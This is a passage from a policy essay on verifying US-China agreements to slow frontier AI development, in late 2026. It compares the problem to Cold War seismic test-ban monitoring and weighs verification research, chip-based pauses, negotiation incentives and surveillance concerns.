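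By early December 2026 DARPA had apparently not announced a programme of this kind.

### What governments did by December 2026

IFP also urged Washington to use its September talks with China to discuss which verification methods the two countries would use, and whether they would check each other or rely on a third party. The published results were more modest. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a new dialogue would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments described the purpose as exchanging "views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government mentioned verification in its statement of purpose.

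US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Neither government appears to have published an account of the November round.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to do this. The channel would carry only what each side chose to report, so it would not verify anything. But regular contact between technical staff could be useful later, as it was for the seismologists who began meeting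 in Geneva in 1976, who also had no power to negotiate.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The verification methods that researchers are developing for data centres would not help much, because a power reading cannot show whether an officer approved a strike.

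Trade disputes continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

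Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six companies that signed the Trump administration's AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. American officials may learn something from these audits about checking an AI company. But unlike an auditor hired by the company, a treaty inspector has to deal with a host who may be trying to deceive him.

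### Whether money can enlarge the field quickly

VELA shows that money can enlarge a small field, since American seismology quickly gained students, jobs and published papers in the 1960s. AI verification is similarly small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described the people working on its tools as a small group of engineers.

VELA's student numbers grew more slowly than its spending, however. A student who started a doctorate on AI verification in 2027 would finish in about 2031 or 2032. If governments want results sooner, they will have to recruit people who already know cryptography, chip design or tamper detection. Finland's chemists did this when they hired a specialist in barbiturates to work on nerve agents. Such recruitment looks fairly promising for AI, since the AViD workshop attracted many people from neighbouring subjects. But AI companies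 want many of the same people and can probably pay them more than a public programme.

Prizes would work best as an addition to steady grants. They cost the sponsor nothing if nobody succeeds, and IFP expects them to attract talent to the subject, but they do not pay salaries during the years of failed attempts. VELA attracted students partly by paying them regular wages.

VELA Uniform's first four years cost well over $1 billion at today's prices, far more than a cluster for AI prototypes would, so money is not the main obstacle. IFP suggests that AI companies donate much of the hardware. This would save public money but give the companies influence over tests of rules they would have to follow. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it published its misleading figure for RAINIER.

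### Whether research can make a pacing rule checkable

In 1960 the United States proposed a treaty threshold that seismologists could not yet monitor. By the late 1960s the Ms:mb method let them do so. Warhead verification researchers also started in the 1960s, but they have not yet solved the initialization problem.

Like seismology, AI verification uses sensors to measure a physical signal, such as the power a chip draws. But physics allows only a few ways to disguise a nuclear explosion, such as setting it off in a large cavity, while programmers can rewrite a training run whenever they discover what the monitor looks for. IFP accepts this and expects developers to refine their safeguards continually, as software companies do, so it proposes paying people to try to defeat them.

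The rule is also harder to define. A ban on large training runs would require inspectors to recognise training, but the automated research that IFP wants to pace is partly inference, because finished models write the code, design the experiments and interpret the results. The same chips could switch between this work and answering customers' questions, and their power use might look much the same, so funding power sensors would do little to help verify the rule. Inspectors would have to examine what the models were doing, by re-running samples of the work or using a trusted AI inspector, both of which would involve a company's secrets.

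A fixed limit also weakens over time. IFP estimates that the computing power needed for a given result may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a forbidden model that needed 300,000 chips today would need 30,000 after one year, 3,000 after two and 300 after three. An inspector who could easily find a cluster of 300,000 chips might never find one of 300. By contrast, a one-kiloton explosion produces the same seismic waves in the same rock every year. Governments could lower the limit each year, but that would catch more ordinary business.

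Another option is a rule that is easier to check. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by members of an interdisciplinary research group, proposes halting production of chips that can train new models while allowing chips that can only run approved ones. Factories could build a model's weights into the chip itself. Inspectors would then watch a few factories and suppliers instead of millions of computations. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

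The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved tenfold every year, a decade would be implausible, though the gains would probably slow if nobody could run large experiments. The proposal uses the same reasoning as the 1963 test ban, in which negotiators who could not agree on how to check underground tests banned the other kinds. Governments would have to give up more than they did then, because they would have to stop making the chips their AI companies most want.

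### Whether missing verification is what blocks an agreement

Suppose that a government gains B if both sides slow down and loses L if it slows down while the other secretly races ahead. It believes the other side will comply with probability p. An agreement is worth more to it than no agreement if

pB − (1 − p)L > 0

which means that

p > L / (B + L)

If the loss from being cheated (L) is nine times the gain from a successful agreement (B), the government must put the probability that the other side will comply (p) above 90 percent. Verification can raise p, because a state that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. It can also lower L, since a government that discovers cheating after a month has lost less than one that discovers it after two years. If L falls to three times B, the threshold drops to 75 percent. But if B is zero or negative, no value of p makes an agreement worthwhile.

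The signatories of the July letter believe that B is positive, or soon will be. For them and for the companies, distrust is a real obstacle. IFP adds that the US government could probably bind American companies by threatening legal action, without new technology, so verification matters mainly between countries.

It is much less clear that Washington and Beijing want an agreement they cannot yet verify. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called it "almost completely good", according to VOA. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate, VOA reported. He said the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A slowdown would tend to preserve the American lead, so China has a reason to refuse one even if every data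 centre could be monitored perfectly.

IFP's own advice may strengthen that reason. It recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which it says could widen the American advantage in computing power from about 10 times to well over 100 times. IFP expects this to give Washington more leverage and time. Chinese officials could just as easily conclude that the United States wanted to lock in its advantage before negotiating.

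Being cheated may also harm the United States less than Americans fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies tested new models for six months before releasing them, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. On this argument, the United States could regulate alone, without a treaty or checks on foreign data centres. But the same analysis expects limits on American computing power to use up part of the lead, and all these figures depend on disputed estimates of how much Chinese developers learn from American ones.

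The test-ban record also suggests that lack of verification is likely to become the main obstacle to a limit only after both governments want one. Better seismology answered most of the technical objections raised in 1999 without changing the position of any main hold-out. In 1963, though, the American and Soviet governments were negotiating seriously about the number of inspections, and better evidence narrowed the gap between them. With AI, both governments could come to want a limit suddenly, for instance after a serious accident, and researchers could not then make up for years of missing work.

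### How closely AI resembles seismology

AI researchers have a large advantage in experimental data. VELA Uniform carried out only seven nuclear tests, whereas one person with one chip can record hundreds of training episodes. AI researchers can also repeat an experiment exactly, or let an opponent try to disguise it, without causing a diplomatic dispute.

Data for an AI programme may be less representative than VELA's. VELA's seismologists could record Soviet explosions from outside the Soviet Union, so they studied the events they wanted to monitor. Researchers cannot record a Chinese data centre's power use from abroad in the same way. The published power studies used a single model of NVIDIA chip, and Bessent said that China was ordering few of that model and building its own chips, according to The Straits Times. A monitor trained on NVIDIA chips could give wrong results for Chinese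 ones, as the Nevada formula did for Soviet explosions, and tests without Chinese hardware would not reveal the error.

Plate tectonics kept people interested in seismic records when interest in a test ban faded. AI verification could have commercial uses instead. It could help companies detect tampering and, as IFP suggests, let them prove to one another that they do not train models on dangerous virology data. These uses could keep verification researchers employed during years without negotiations. But a company that pays for a method can keep it private, and the WWSSN was valuable mainly because anyone could buy its records.

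A record of everything a data centre computes would reveal model weights, research methods and customers' data, whereas a record of an earthquake reveals nobody's secrets. Amodo proposes that the parties agree on a few narrow claims and make only those checkable. The need to protect secrets makes AI verification more like warhead verification than seismology, and warhead researchers have worked on this problem for decades without a treaty to use their results.

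Testbeds make part of the research easier to publish, because a team can run public models on a cluster that holds no secrets. But IFP wants American intelligence agencies to attack the pilot data centre, and they would probably classify the best attacks they found. Foreign governments would then have to trust that the system had passed the test, as they once had to trust AFTAC's yield estimates.

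VELA's seismograph network never extended to the Soviet Union. If an AI verification programme similarly left out China, Chinese engineers would first see the system when American diplomats proposed it, and would have good reason to suspect a hidden weakness. IFP would place the consortium under an American agency, but it separately recommends that the national AI institutes work with China on verification.

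A few researchers have already begun work on joint verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western co-authors, examines what the two countries could verify together, drawing on their past cooperation. It argues that verification could make more agreements possible on risks that cross borders. A joint experiment in which each country monitored one of the other's computing clusters would test this better than any paper. The equivalent experiment for nuclear tests took place 29 years after VELA began.

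The comparison is weakest on time. VELA took until the late 1960s to reach the capability that American negotiators had wanted in 1963, and the government then took about 15 years to accept roughly the right correction to its estimates of Soviet yields.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. IFP also cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which AI systems do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. The Oxford survey of 2025 estimated that states could verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres after five years of serious effort. If that effort began in January 2027, it would end in January 2032, nearly four years after OpenAI's target and around METR's date.

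The developers' dates are goals and may slip. AI systems could also speed up verification research, though they would help people look for ways to cheat too. Even so, a programme that copied VELA's pace would risk missing the period when its sponsors most needed it. To avoid this, an AI programme would have to build pilots while training people, and accept crude methods at first.

### Delay, surveillance and inspections

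Nate Soares of MIRI thought the July letter understated the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it at once. Someone with this view might worry that several years of research on how to slow down could become an excuse for not slowing down. The history gives this worry some support. According to one former official, opponents of a complete test ban welcomed the delay that CORRTEX caused, and Plant had similar suspicions about Britain's warhead research.

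thezvi agreed with much of this criticism but defended the letter, because a stronger one would have had fewer signatures, and because a government that had not prepared would have only worse ways of stopping. A firmer safeguard would be to decide beforehand which event triggers a slowdown and which level of checking is good enough. IFP proposes thresholds of this kind but does not ask anyone to commit to acting on them. Without a commitment, officials could keep asking for better verification, as they did when they tightened the standard for yield estimates.

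Other critics fear the consequences if verification works. Some opponents of the letter saw it as the start of an "international tyranny", and one OpenAI employee who signed it promised to resist a "bureaucratic hell" of requirements that nobody could meet, according to thezvi. Devices that report what computers are doing could also help a government watch its citizens. IFP proposes limiting the devices to revealing whether an operator is following an agreed rule, and avoiding the creation of an agency that officials could easily misuse. Such devices would expose much less than sending inspectors through every building.

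However, a sensor's design does not determine who receives its readings, so the protection would depend on law as well as engineering. The research is also not neutral about slowing down. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who describes himself as no expert, welcomes the prospect that better tools would make a treaty cheaper and therefore more likely. People who oppose any slowdown can reasonably object to the research for the same reason. Their objection is weaker for someone who thinks a government might impose a slowdown anyway after a disaster, because without these tools it would use blunter methods.

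Scher and Thiergart argued that governments may not need new technology if they give inspectors generous access. But it is difficult to persuade a government to grant that access. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections only after its politics had changed, and a data centre also holds commercial secrets that a missile factory does not. David expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off, and that verification tools would allow them to be switched back on.

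Inspections are therefore the best fallback if a crisis comes before the devices are ready, but they also need practice, as Britain and Norway found in their exercises. IFP's proposals deal mostly with devices and intelligence. Mock inspections of a working data centre would need little new technology, and governments could begin them in 2027.
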